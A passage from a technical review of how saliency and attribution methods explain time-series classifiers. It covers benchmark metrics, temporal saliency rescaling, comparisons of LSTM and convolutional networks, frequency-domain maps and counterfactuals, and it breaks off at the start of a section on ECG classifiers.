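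To find out which samples a network relies on, the experimenters erase the highest-scored ones and measure how much accuracy drops. They erase a fixed share of the total relevance rather than a fixed number of samples, because the scores fall steeply after the first few. They replace the erased samples with values generated by the same process as the background, which are more natural than zeros. The altered series still differ somewhat from the training data, which never contains a half-erased block.

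They then compare the marked samples with the known answer, using the scores as weights:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum R(\text{marked and informative})}{\sum R(\text{marked})}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum R(\text{marked and informative})}{\sum R(\text{informative})}$$

Suppose a map gives two informative samples the scores 6 and 1 and two noise samples the scores 2 and 1. If the test marks the samples with scores 6 and 2, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/7 = 0.86. Counting the samples without weighting them by score would give 0.5 for both. The benchmark erases increasing amounts of relevance and reports the areas under the precision and recall curves, but only for networks with an accuracy above 95 per cent.

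The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, erasing samples in the order of any method's scores lowered accuracy about as much as erasing them in random order. For the TCN, erasing them in the order of the plain gradient's or SmoothGrad's scores lowered accuracy most steeply. But the methods that caused the steepest losses usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep loss did not indicate a good map.

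### The right time step but the wrong channel

Most methods were much better at finding the informative time steps than the informative channels. If one channel had a high score at a time step, nearly all the others did too. Ismail's 2022 dissertation attributes poor maps to vanishing saliency in recurrent networks and to the mixing of time and channel in the others.

The experimenters tested the second reason by treating each recording as a picture. An image network's filters slide across channels as well as along time, and its maps did separate informative from uninformative channels. The experimenters also reshaped 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into time series. The TCN's maps were clear when each digit was one channel of 784 steps, but not when it was split into two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. They don't recommend treating time series as pictures, because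 this often lowers accuracy, and they leave the mathematical cause unexplained.

A simple case suggests one possible cause. Suppose the first layer has a single filter that covers all channels at one time step, with a weight $w_d$ for each channel. The gradient then splits into two factors:

$$g_{t,d} = a_t \, w_d$$

Here $a_t$ is the effect of the filter's output at time step $t$ on the class score. If the informative channels differ between recordings, the filter needs a substantial weight for every channel, so the gradient at an informative time step is high in every channel. A network with more filters can learn finer patterns, but it can also classify well without learning them.

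Such a map may even be correct. If a network adds up all 50 channels at a time step, noise in the uninformative channels affects its class score. The map then shows what the network uses, but the benchmark counts the noise channels as errors.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

The benchmark's remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately and then combines them. It works on top of any method that produces a map $R$:

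1. Compute the map for the original series $X$.
2. For each time step $t$, set all channels at that step to zero, which gives the series $X^{(t)}$, and compute a new map. The score of the time step is the total change in the map:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{s,j} \left| R_{s,j}(X) - R_{s,j}(X^{(t)}) \right|$$

3. If $\Delta_t$ is above a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero, compute a new map for each, and score each channel by the total change in the same way. If $\Delta_t$ is below the threshold, give all channels at that step a score of zero.
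4. Multiply the score of the time step by the score of the channel.

Step 3 of the published pseudocode is ambiguous. The text describes hiding a channel at one time step, but the formula hides it throughout the series. The stated amount of computation is consistent with the text.

The table shows the published results for the TCN. The last column for each design gives the area under the accuracy curve as relevant samples are erased, where lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns.

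| Method | Middle Box: precision | Recall | Precision-recall | Accuracy | Moving Box: precision | Recall | Precision-recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
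| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

Rescaling improves every measure, but the maps are still poor. More than 35 per cent of the samples in the normal boxes are informative, so marking samples at random would give a precision of about 0.35 or more at each level. The example maps also improved for the other networks, except with SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP.

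The method computes one new map for each time step and one for each channel at every time step above the threshold. For a recording with 50 time steps and 50 channels, that makes 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 maps if a tenth of the time steps pass, and 2,550 without a threshold. Hiding channels in groups of ten reduces the 300 to 75. Scoring each channel once for the whole series takes 50 + 50 = 100 maps, but it can't show that a channel matters more at one time than at another.

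Rescaling can help with recurrent networks because it measures changes in the map, not in the network's output. In the recurrent switch described earlier, the gradient for the pulse is almost zero, but hiding the pulse raises the gradient for the last sample from about 0.08 to 1. This is a large change in the map, so the pulse gets a high score.

Rescaling scores each sample by how much the map changes when that sample is replaced with zero. It fails with plain gradient maps on a classifier that is just a weighted sum. That classifier's gradient is the same for every input, so replacing a sample never changes the map, and every rescaled score is zero. Samples recorded as zero also score zero, because replacing them changes nothing.

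Conference reviewers of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* said the remedy was computationally demanding and lacked guidance on how to set the threshold. They also asked for a theory of why LSTMs are harder to interpret. One reviewer objected that most of the data were images with one axis relabeled as time. The published version partly addresses this with seven kinds of background, but in most designs the signal is still a constant shift.

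### Networks trained on noisy series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022; journal version 2023), arguing that a network can recognise a constant shift from a static property such as the mean, without learning anything about time. They also object that the benchmark assumes the network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else.

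A network that averages every sample would classify "Middle Box" recordings with a plain-noise background almost perfectly, and its correct gradient map would be uniform. Shifting 35 per cent of the samples by 1 moves the mean of the whole recording by 0.35, while noise typically moves the mean of 2,500 samples by only 0.02. Even when only 4 per cent of the samples are informative, the mean alone would give the right label about 98 per cent of the time, enough to pass the benchmark's accuracy requirement.

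Turbé and colleagues created an artificial dataset whose samples have six channels and 500 time steps. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a 100-step burst that oscillates at a random frequency between 10 and 50. The label depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. Some of the other channels contain square waves as distractions. A classifier has to measure both frequencies and combine them, so it can't rely on the signal's mean. They also used the FordA engine noise dataset and a set of electrocardiograms.

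They trained a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer on each dataset. During training, they replaced up to 80 per cent of each series with random noise, in blocks of up to seven time steps. The test uses the same noise, so the networks have already been trained on it.

The altered series still differ slightly from the training data, although Turbé and colleagues conclude that they no longer do. The noise falls at random places in training, but where the map is highest in the test. A series in which noise covers exactly the two bursts and nothing else would be rare in training.

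Their measure of the damage is the relative fall in the predicted probability $S$ when noise turns the series $X$ into $\bar{X}$:

$$\tilde{S}(\bar{X}) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 gives $\tilde{S} = 0.5$. They replace the samples with positive scores, starting with the highest, and plot $\tilde{S}$ against the replaced fraction of the whole series. Their main metric, $A_{\text{top}}$, is the area under this curve. After the last positive score, the curve continues at the same height to the right-hand edge, so the area is larger when replacing only a few samples causes a large fall. If the fall grows evenly to 0.8 by the time 20 per cent of the series is replaced, the area is 0.72, compared with 0.56 if it takes 60 per cent.

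Their other metric also uses the area $A_{\text{bottom}}$ for replacement from the lowest positive score up, which should be small:

$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

They call this a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect map scores 0.5 instead of 1. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for five of their six methods.

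| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Random order | KernelSHAP | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | LSTM | 94.2% | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.554 |
| Artificial | Convolutional | 95.8% | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| Artificial | Transformer | 92.9% | 0.407 | 0.362 | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
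| FordA | LSTM | 77.0% | 0.181 | 0.207 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.364 | 0.380 |
| FordA | Convolutional | 93.6% | 0.214 | 0.247 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.499 |
| FordA | Transformer | 85.4% | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.438 | 0.650 |
| Electrocardiograms | LSTM | 93.9% | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.326 | 0.348 |
| Electrocardiograms | Convolutional | 95.8% | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
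| Electrocardiograms | Transformer | 95.7% | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.619 |

The convolutional network scores well above the LSTM on the artificial data and FordA, but the LSTM scores slightly higher on the electrocardiograms with integrated gradients and Shapley sampling. KernelSHAP does worse than a random order in four of the nine rows.

The methods differ clearly, unlike in the 2020 benchmark, and the best choice depends on the network. Shapley sampling performs best in every case except the convolutional network on electrocardiograms, where DeepSHAP is best. DeepSHAP also has the highest $F$ for the convolutional network on all three datasets. For the LSTM, integrated gradients is a second choice that takes less compute.

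DeepLIFT performs almost as well as integrated gradients on the convolutional networks but much worse than it on the LSTMs. This fits the earlier observation that DeepLIFT's scores don't add up correctly when a network multiplies signals, as LSTM gates do.

### Ranks rather than shares

A map may put the time steps in the right order and still give them the wrong proportions. To examine this, Turbé and colleagues compare the share of positive relevance that they have replaced with the share of the damage it has caused:

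$$\mathrm{TIC}(k) = \frac{\text{relevance of the replaced samples}}{\text{all positive relevance}}, \qquad \tilde{S}_A(k) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X}_k)}{S(X) - S(\bar{X}_{\text{all}})}$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of positively scored samples replaced, starting with the highest, and $\bar{X}_{\text{all}}$ is the series after all of them are replaced. If scores measured shares of the decision, the two quantities would be equal, so replacing samples that hold 30 per cent of the relevance would cause 30 per cent of the total fall.

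No method came close to this on any of the three networks. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores can be used to rank samples. A sample with a score of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but it doesn't necessarily account for 10 per cent of a prediction of 1.

Even a correct map can show this mismatch when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example of an engine with two pulses, each pulse deserves half of the relevance, but losing one lowers the probability only about 5 per cent as much as losing both. In such cases, no single set of shares predicts the effect of every replacement, so a reader shouldn't take a score as a percentage of the decision.

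### Why a lower score need not mean a worse map

The 2022 scores might be lower for the LSTM because its maps are worse. Vanishing saliency could be one reason, but it can't explain the whole gap because it affects only methods that use gradients. Shapley sampling doesn't use gradients, and it still scored 0.554 for the LSTM and 0.757 for the convolutional network on the artificial data.

The LSTM may spread its reliance over more time steps. Suppose one network relies equally on 5 of 100 time steps and another equally on 50, and each network's probability falls in proportion to how many of those steps are replaced, reaching zero when all of them are. With perfect maps, $A_{\text{top}}$ is 0.975 for the first network and 0.75 for the second. A random order gives 0.5 for both, so subtracting the random score does not remove the difference.

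One network may also tolerate noise better than the other. If noise in the same places lowers its probability only half as much, all its areas will be half as large. This probably doesn't explain the results on the artificial data, where random replacement gave almost equal scores for the LSTM (0.302) and the convolutional network (0.312). The random scores don't show how widely each network's evidence is spread.

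A map's score also depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose that erasing all the evidence leaves any two-class network at a probability of 0.5. A network that starts at 0.95 then loses 47 per cent of its probability, and one that starts at 0.70 loses 29 per cent, however good their maps are. On FordA, the LSTM was right 77 per cent of the time and the convolutional network 94 per cent, so the low scores of the LSTM's maps on this dataset are weak evidence of the maps' quality.

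Turbé and colleagues also trained only one network of each kind per dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of a particular training run. The training run can have a large effect. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) examines LSTMs that predict how long an engine will last. Training the same LSTM from different random starting points produced maps with a rank correlation of only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Adding slight noise to the input of one trained network left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98, so a map can be stable under noise and still change considerably when the network is retrained.

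*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) compares financial forecasting networks over 13 training runs and finds that their attributions also vary with the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The study used DeepSHAP for its convolutional networks and KernelSHAP, with far fewer examples, for its LSTMs. Its results can therefore be used to compare optimizers within one architecture, but a difference between the architectures' maps could come from the attribution method.

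### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied six methods to a convolutional network and an LSTM, with five random seeds for each experiment. The paper's own method, also called ShapeX, learns short typical shapes, cuts the series where those shapes occur, and computes Shapley values for the pieces. It hides a piece by replacing it with a straight line between its ends.

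Four of the five datasets are artificial and contain series of 800 time steps. The class depends on the number of inserted patterns in two of them and on the type of pattern in the other two. In each pair, one dataset has patterns as high as the background, and the other has patterns that are clearly higher. The fifth dataset contains heartbeats in which experts marked regions. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for three of the methods.

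| Dataset | Integrated gradients: convolutional | LSTM | TimeX++: convolutional | LSTM | ShapeX: convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns, equal height | 0.339 | 0.475 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.620 | 0.742 |
| Number of patterns, greater height | 0.410 | 0.514 | 0.196 | 0.480 | 0.810 | 0.817 |
| Type of pattern, equal height | 0.343 | 0.247 | 0.116 | 0.131 | 0.695 | 0.603 |
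| Type of pattern, greater height | 0.353 | 0.445 | 0.117 | 0.317 | 0.679 | 0.670 |
| Heartbeats | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.673 | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.721 |

Integrated gradients found the marked samples better with the LSTM on four of the five datasets. Across all six methods, the LSTM had the higher score in 18 of 30 comparisons. It scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons where the number of patterns determined the class, but in only 7 of the other 18. The task seems to matter more than any general advantage of one architecture.

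These results measure something different from the older ones, so they don't refute them. The series have a single channel, so a map doesn't have to identify the right one. The scores also measure how well a map locates the planted patterns, not how much the network's output depends on the marked samples. An LSTM might score higher only because it uses more of each pattern.

Map quality can differ as much between two convolutional networks as between a convolutional network and an LSTM, so knowing that a classifier is convolutional is not enough to predict how good its maps will be. In the data that Baer and colleagues made to compare tests of maps, a residual network and InceptionTime distinguished low from high plateaus with 99 and 98 per cent accuracy. For the high plateaus, the plain gradient's corrected location score was 0.23 for the residual network and 0.50 for InceptionTime. With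 integrated gradients, the residual network scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.23 for InceptionTime.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) also uses both kinds of network, mainly to test methods that alter a series to change its label. Two of the five methods succeeded almost every time with both networks. M-CELS, which makes small changes to the series, succeeded more often with the convolutional network than with the LSTM. These success rates measure how easily each network's label changes, and the same alteration can affect two networks differently even if their maps are equally good.

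### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use networks of equal accuracy and similar confidence, and should keep the method, baseline and filler the same throughout. It would also train each kind of network several times. If the maps of two LSTMs differ from each other as much as they differ from a convolutional network's map, the architecture isn't the reason.

The comparison should then swap the maps. For each recording, the experimenter removes the time steps that the LSTM's map ranks highest and tests both networks, then repeats this with the same number of steps from the convolutional network's map. If, for example, the LSTM's probability falls by 0.2 with its own map and by 0.5 with the other, its own map has missed time steps that the LSTM depends on. If each network's probability falls most with its own map, the maps are picking up real differences in what the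 networks use, even if one network's probability falls less overall.

The brain-scan experiment described earlier did half of this. The LSTM lost less accuracy with its own map than with the map from the network with input-cell attention. This is better evidence that the LSTM's map was poor than any difference between the scores of separate networks. But both networks were recurrent, and the maps were plain gradients.

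*TimeSliver* (2026) comes close to swapping architectures. It takes most of its maps from a convolutional network, then retrains four kinds of network on the selected time steps and averages the results. The accuracies of the four differ by only 3 to 4 per cent. None of them is recurrent, and as with ROAR, the retrained networks are not the ones the maps explain.

Hybrid networks offer another way to compare the two architectures at equal accuracy. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025), the classifier to be explained is an LSTM-FCN, which joins an LSTM to a fully convolutional network. The final layer weights the outputs of both branches and adds them up:

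$$S_c = b_c + w_{\text{conv}}^c \cdot \bar{A} + w_{\text{rec}}^c \cdot h$$

Here $\bar{A}$ contains the averages of the feature maps and $h$ is the LSTM's output. Each branch's share of the class score can be computed exactly, so one could draw a separate map for each branch and remove the time steps that either map selects.

The two branches are trained together, however, so the LSTM may not learn patterns that the convolutional branch already detects well. In the original LSTM-FCN, the LSTM also receives the series with its time and channel dimensions swapped. It therefore processes a single-channel series in one step, and its map can't show how an ordinary LSTM would process the same series over time.

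## What if the evidence does not lie at particular time steps?

Suppose a classifier has to tell slow sine waves from fast ones of the same height. Each wave starts at a random point in its cycle, so any value at any single time step is equally likely in both classes. Because the classes differ only in frequency, a map over time spreads across the whole series, and the reader learns little from it even if it is faithful.

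### A correct map with nothing to read

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a network for this task by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The slow waves have frequencies around 1 hertz (one cycle a second) and the fast ones around 4 hertz. The network has one filter that passes only frequencies below 2.5 hertz and another that passes only those above. After a rectifier and global average pooling, each class score measures how much of the wave got through that class's filter.

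Integrated gradients gave this network striped maps. An ideal filter that passes every frequency above 2.5 hertz unchanged and blocks the rest shows why. For a 4-hertz wave and a baseline of zero, the gradient is $1/(2T)$ wherever the wave is positive and $-1/(2T)$ wherever it is negative. Each time step therefore scores

$$R_t = \frac{|x_t|}{2T}$$

If the wave has a height of 1, these scores add up to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, which is the whole class score. The map is correct, but it does little more than redraw the signal, with a stripe at every peak and trough, or eight stripes a second. A 6-hertz wave would get stripes of the same height, but closer together.

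### The latent-space study

In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested how far this problem extends. They call a property such as frequency "latent" because it describes the series as a whole rather than particular time steps. In four of their ten artificial experiments, the label depends on a local shape that fills a fifth of the series, at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, each series is one sine wave or a sum of ten, and the classes differ only in frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude.

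*What about the Latent Space?* applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP to convolutional and recurrent networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy, in per cent, as reported in that paper. "Guided" marks networks that had the saliency guided training described earlier.

| Network | Local shape | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
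| LSTM, guided | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Convolutional | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Convolutional, guided | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Temporal convolutional | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

The maps became unreadable when the label depended on frequency, phase or amplitude. The networks had mostly learned these properties, so a failure to learn can't explain the poor maps, except for phase in the two LSTMs without attention, which did little better than chance. The ordinary convolutional network was least accurate on local shapes, the one kind of evidence that a map over time displays well.

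Schröder and colleagues suggest using this difference as a first clue. If several methods highlight one segment, the network probably relies on a local shape. If the maps make no sense, they recommend looking at counterfactual series, which show a change that would alter the label. But an unreadable map is weak evidence of a latent feature, because a noisy method or an unsuitable baseline can also produce an unreadable map.

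### Scoring frequencies instead of time steps

The classifier doesn't have to change for a method to score something other than time steps. If a transform $T$ turns the series $x$ into new coordinates $z$, and its inverse recovers $x$ exactly, one can explain the function

$$M'(z) = M\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

where $M$ is the original classifier. An added step in front of the network converts $z$ back into the series, so the output stays the same. A method that scores inputs now scores the coordinates of $z$.

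The Fourier transform describes a series of $N$ samples as a sum of waves:

$$x_t = \sum_k \Big[p_k \cos\tfrac{2\pi k t}{N} + q_k \sin\tfrac{2\pi k t}{N}\Big]$$

The numbers $p_k$ and $q_k$ give the strength and phase of the wave that completes $k$ cycles in the recording. By the chain rule, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives this wave the score

$$R_k = p_k \sum_t \bar g_t \cos\tfrac{2\pi k t}{N} + q_k \sum_t \bar g_t \sin\tfrac{2\pi k t}{N}$$

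Here $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient for time step $t$ along the path. The gradients and the total credit are the same as in the map over time, but the credit is divided among frequencies instead of time steps. The signal in the example contains a single 4-hertz wave, so 4 hertz gets the entire 0.32 and every other frequency gets zero. Kechris and colleagues prove that, in their small network, a wave's score is $ab/\pi$, where $a$ is the wave's height and $b$ is the factor by which the filter amplifies its frequency.

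A plain gradient would be less clear even in these coordinates. The recording contains no 12-hertz wave, but the gradient at 12 hertz is about −0.11 because adding such a wave would lower the class score.

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) does the same for layer-wise relevance propagation. The added layer passes relevance back from the samples to the waves that make them up. Suppose a sample has a value of 4, with 3 coming from a slow wave and 1 from a fast one, and its relevance is 0.8. The usual proportional rule gives 0.6 to the slow wave and 0.2 to the fast one. Adding up each wave's shares over all samples gives its score. The paper applies the method to audio and heartbeat classifiers and shows that it can expose networks that rely on accidental cues in the data.

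### Results in other spaces

Rezaei and Liu compared nine methods in several "explanation spaces", including the min-zero and difference versions described earlier. They set all coordinates with non-negligible scores to zero and counted how often the label changed. They also measured sparsity, which is 1 if a single coordinate has all the relevance and 0 if all coordinates have equal relevance. The table shows both measures for integrated gradients on a residual network. They omitted sparsity where fewer than half of the labels changed.

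| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, engine noise | 51%, 0.58 | 98%, 0.90 | 51%, 0.43 | 51%, 0.40 |
| GunPoint, hand movement | 50%, 0.48 | 64%, 0.88 | 70%, 0.69 | 54%, 0.60 |
| ECG5000, heartbeats | 5% | 54%, 0.76 | 100%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.37 |
| ElectricDevices, power use | 100%, 0.67 | 98%, 0.54 | 99%, 0.64 | 75%, 0.77 |

Seven of the nine methods scored 51 or 52 per cent on FordA over time. This suggests that erasing the marked samples left nearly flat series that all got the same label, which would change about half of the labels in a dataset with two classes of similar size. The 51 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the maps were right. The 98 per cent for frequency can't come from giving every series the same label. Changing the space doesn't help every method, though, as DeepLIFT changed no labels on FordA in any space with InceptionTime.

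The sparsity of an attribution map can depend on the signal as much as on the network. For GunPoint, Rezaei and Liu expected the difference space to be the sparsest, but the frequency space was. They suspect this is because slow hand movements contain only a few low frequencies. Integrated gradients gives an absent frequency a score of zero, so the map would be sparse whatever the network had learned.

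Kechris and colleagues tested their method, cross-domain integrated gradients, on a convolutional network with attention that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. The method produces a map of the frequencies the network relied on. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats a minute, the map highlighted the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats a minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. An engineer could use such a map to spot estimates based on arm movement.

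Removing the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the heart-rate estimate by 66 beats a minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3 per cent of time steps. This result is less impressive than it seems, because a clean pulse signal has most of its strength in two frequencies. Removing them can erase the heartbeat from the whole recording, while removing 3 per cent of the time steps leaves most beats in place. Removing random frequencies would have been a better comparison. The same paper includes a random control in its test of a transformer that detects seizures, where it splits the input into statistically independent sources. Deleting the top-ranked source changed the predicted probability by 0.177, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

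### Which space?

A pulse one sample long fills a map over frequency, as a sine wave fills a map over time, because the pulse contains all frequencies in equal strength. A classifier that detects the pulse would get a flat frequency map, however simple its rule. The user therefore has to choose a space, but the right choice depends on what the network has learned, which is what the user wants to find out.

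Test scores don't establish which space to use for a map. Kechris and colleagues measured cumulative prediction difference for Fourier maps and for maps over the cepstrum, which comes from applying a second transform to the logarithm of the spectrum. When averages were used as replacements, the cepstrum scored 1.183 and the Fourier map 0.207 on the physical-activity dataset PAM. On Wafer the order reversed, with 0.244 for the cepstrum and 0.772 for the Fourier map. TIMING, which produces maps over time, scored between the two on both datasets. These scores are hard to compare because removing one coordinate of the spectrum or cepstrum can alter every time step, so removing the same share of coordinates doesn't damage the series equally in each space. Kechris and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen space produces maps that look clean but mislead.

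*On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) found a case of this kind. A signal can't be both very short in time and very narrow in frequency, so if the time and frequency maps are both sharply focused, the network should be using two different features. Yet DeepLIFT produced such pairs of maps for 42 per cent of the artificial series in a class whose only feature was a local shape. The frequency map marked a peak that the experimenters had not planted as evidence.

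Feeding the network single sine waves revealed a likely reason. A convolutional filter can respond equally to a weak fast wave and a strong slow one. For example, the filter −1, 2, −1 doubles the height of a wave with a period of four samples but doesn't change the height of one with a period of six, so a fast wave of height 1 and a slow wave of height 2 both come out with a height of 2. The unplanted peak may therefore have affected the output, in which case the frequency map was faithful even though it marked something irrelevant to the task.

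A short-time Fourier transform shows which frequencies are present at different times by analysing one window of the series after another. Shorter windows give coarser frequency resolution. A one-second window can separate frequencies about 1 hertz apart, but with a window of a tenth of a second they must be at least about 10 hertz apart. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) uses this transform in SpectralX, which alters parts of the time-frequency representation, converts the result back into a series and runs the classifier on it. SpectralX uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with both LSTMs and convolutional networks.

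Two related methods, FreqRISE and FLEXtime, hide frequencies. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that FreqRISE needs many random masks and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning a mask over frequency bands, but it uses one mask for the entire recording, so it can't show when a frequency mattered.

### From where to what

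Even when the evidence lies in one place, a map over time does not show which property of the signal the network relies on. The network may respond to a pulse's height, steep rise, width or delay after an earlier pulse, and all four can produce the same highlight.

A counterfactual series can distinguish these possibilities. If lowering a pulse from 5 to 3 changes the label from "faulty" to "healthy", the pulse's height matters. Like occlusion, counterfactuals can also show whether a network needs both of two pulses or only one. But a series usually has many counterfactuals. Delaying the pulse might also change the label, and a user who sees only the lowered pulse wouldn't know that.

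Native Guide starts from a similar training series with a different label and copies values from it into the original until the label changes. Schröder and colleagues found that its output correctly showed differences in phase or amplitude in their artificial series. A difference in frequency would be harder to show, because a 1-hertz and a 4-hertz wave differ almost everywhere, and copying part of one into the other creates a splice of the two rather than a wave of a new frequency. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* presents CELT, which edits as few short segments as possible. This keeps the result easy to read but makes CELT equally unsuited to changes in frequency.

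*Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (Schlegel, Keim and Sutter, 2024) introduces Sequence Dreaming, a method for finding what a network responds to in general. It starts from a typical series and adjusts the values until the class score reaches a high target. This alone tends to produce noise, so the method also penalises large values and jumps between neighbouring samples. However, some filters respond most strongly to the patterns this penalty suppresses. The filter −1, 2, −1, for example, responds most strongly to a jagged pattern. A smooth result may therefore reflect the method's settings rather than the network.

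### Named features in GRAIL

GRAIL, the method from Menadjiev and colleagues discussed earlier, credits named features of a region instead of its samples. Its standard list includes the region's average level, slope, variability, and the height and position of its main peak. Features treated as "present" keep their recorded values, while "absent" ones take values from a reference group, such as normal heartbeats. A generator then redraws the region to match these values.

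Suppose a network's score is the area of a pulse, its height times its width. The reference pulse has a height of 2 and a width of 10, and the recorded pulse has a height of 5 and a width of 12, so the score rises from 20 to 60. If the height is restored first, it adds 30 and the width then adds 10. If the width is restored first, it adds 4 and the height then adds 36. The averages are 33 for height and 7 for width. A map over time would show only that the pulse added 40 to the score. With several regions, GRAIL averages over the orders that restore each region's features consecutively, which gives the Owen values from game theory.

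The sharp central spike, called the QRS complex, had the highest total in 31 of 40 abnormal heartbeats. In one of them it contributed 5.70 to the log-odds of the abnormal class, of which 4.16 came from a raised level, a detail that an ordinary map lacks. GRAIL can also score evidence outside the series. For a network that detects an enlarged heart chamber from an electrocardiogram and the patient's age and sex, age had an average absolute score of 1.66, higher than any region of the signal.

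The named features cover only part of what the network uses. GRAIL puts whatever these features can't reproduce into an unnamed remainder for each region, so that the scores add up to the change in output. On FordA, with the default generator, the named features received only 18 per cent of the credit. A rougher generator raised this to about half but gave a less faithful ranking. The full calculation took about 18 seconds per heartbeat, and a learned approximation is roughly a thousand times faster but less faithful on artificial data. Menadjiev and colleagues tested GRAIL only on InceptionTime and haven't yet studied whether experts find its explanations useful.

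### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the features inside the network instead of taking them from a list. It learns a large dictionary of patterns in another network's internal values and reconstructs those values for each input from a few entries. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed one for networks that predict outcomes such as death from 48 hours of intensive-care records. It reconstructs the internal vector for variable $v$ at time $t$ as

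$$\hat H_{t,v} = b + \sum_k a_k(t)\, w_{k,v}\, p_k$$

The dictionary has 1,280 entries, shared by all patients. Each entry $k$ has a vector $p_k$ and a few nonzero weights $w_{k,v}$ that identify its variables. Its activity $a_k(t)$ is limited to at most four bell-shaped time windows. A separately trained selector then picks the windows that matter most for a patient's prediction.

To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues replaced the highest-scored measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. On four of five networks, replacing the measurements chosen by their method changed the prediction more than replacing those chosen by any alternative, for example by 0.097 on average compared with 0.062 for temporal saliency rescaling. On the fifth, the change was only 0.016, compared with 0.071. They attribute this to the way that network averages its internal values,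 which blurs the variables together.

The entries list variables and times, but a person still has to work out what pattern of values each one represents. A language model was given the patients in whom each entry was most active and wrote a label for the entry. Four clinicians gave 30 of these labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, written explanations based on the dictionary were no longer clearly better than those based on ordinary scores. The time windows also made the entries easier to read but hardly affected faithfulness. Retraining the whole system produced entries whose variables overlapped by 77 per cent with those in the first set, so the dictionary is fairly stable but not unique.

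The five networks are transformers or hybrids of a transformer and another sequence model, so the results don't show how well the method works on convolutional or recurrent classifiers. The method also needs internal values that each belong to a single variable. The standard convolutional network and the LSTM mix the variables in their first layer, so neither provides such values without a change to its design.

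## Does a map that agrees with experts show that the model reasons as they do?

Cardiologists have written rules that specify which wave in which lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG) to examine for each diagnosis. Researchers can therefore compare an ECG classifier's map with medical practice in detail, and many take a match as a sign that the network has learned some cardiology. For example, the full title of *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) ends with "Reveals Learned Features Similar to Diagnostic Criteria". A match shows that the map is plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the network the more easily the map could have matched for some other reason.

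### Waves and leads

A standard ECG has 12 leads, which record the same heartbeat from different angles. The chest leads are V1 to V6. The other six, the limb leads, are largely redundant, since four of them can be calculated from the other two.

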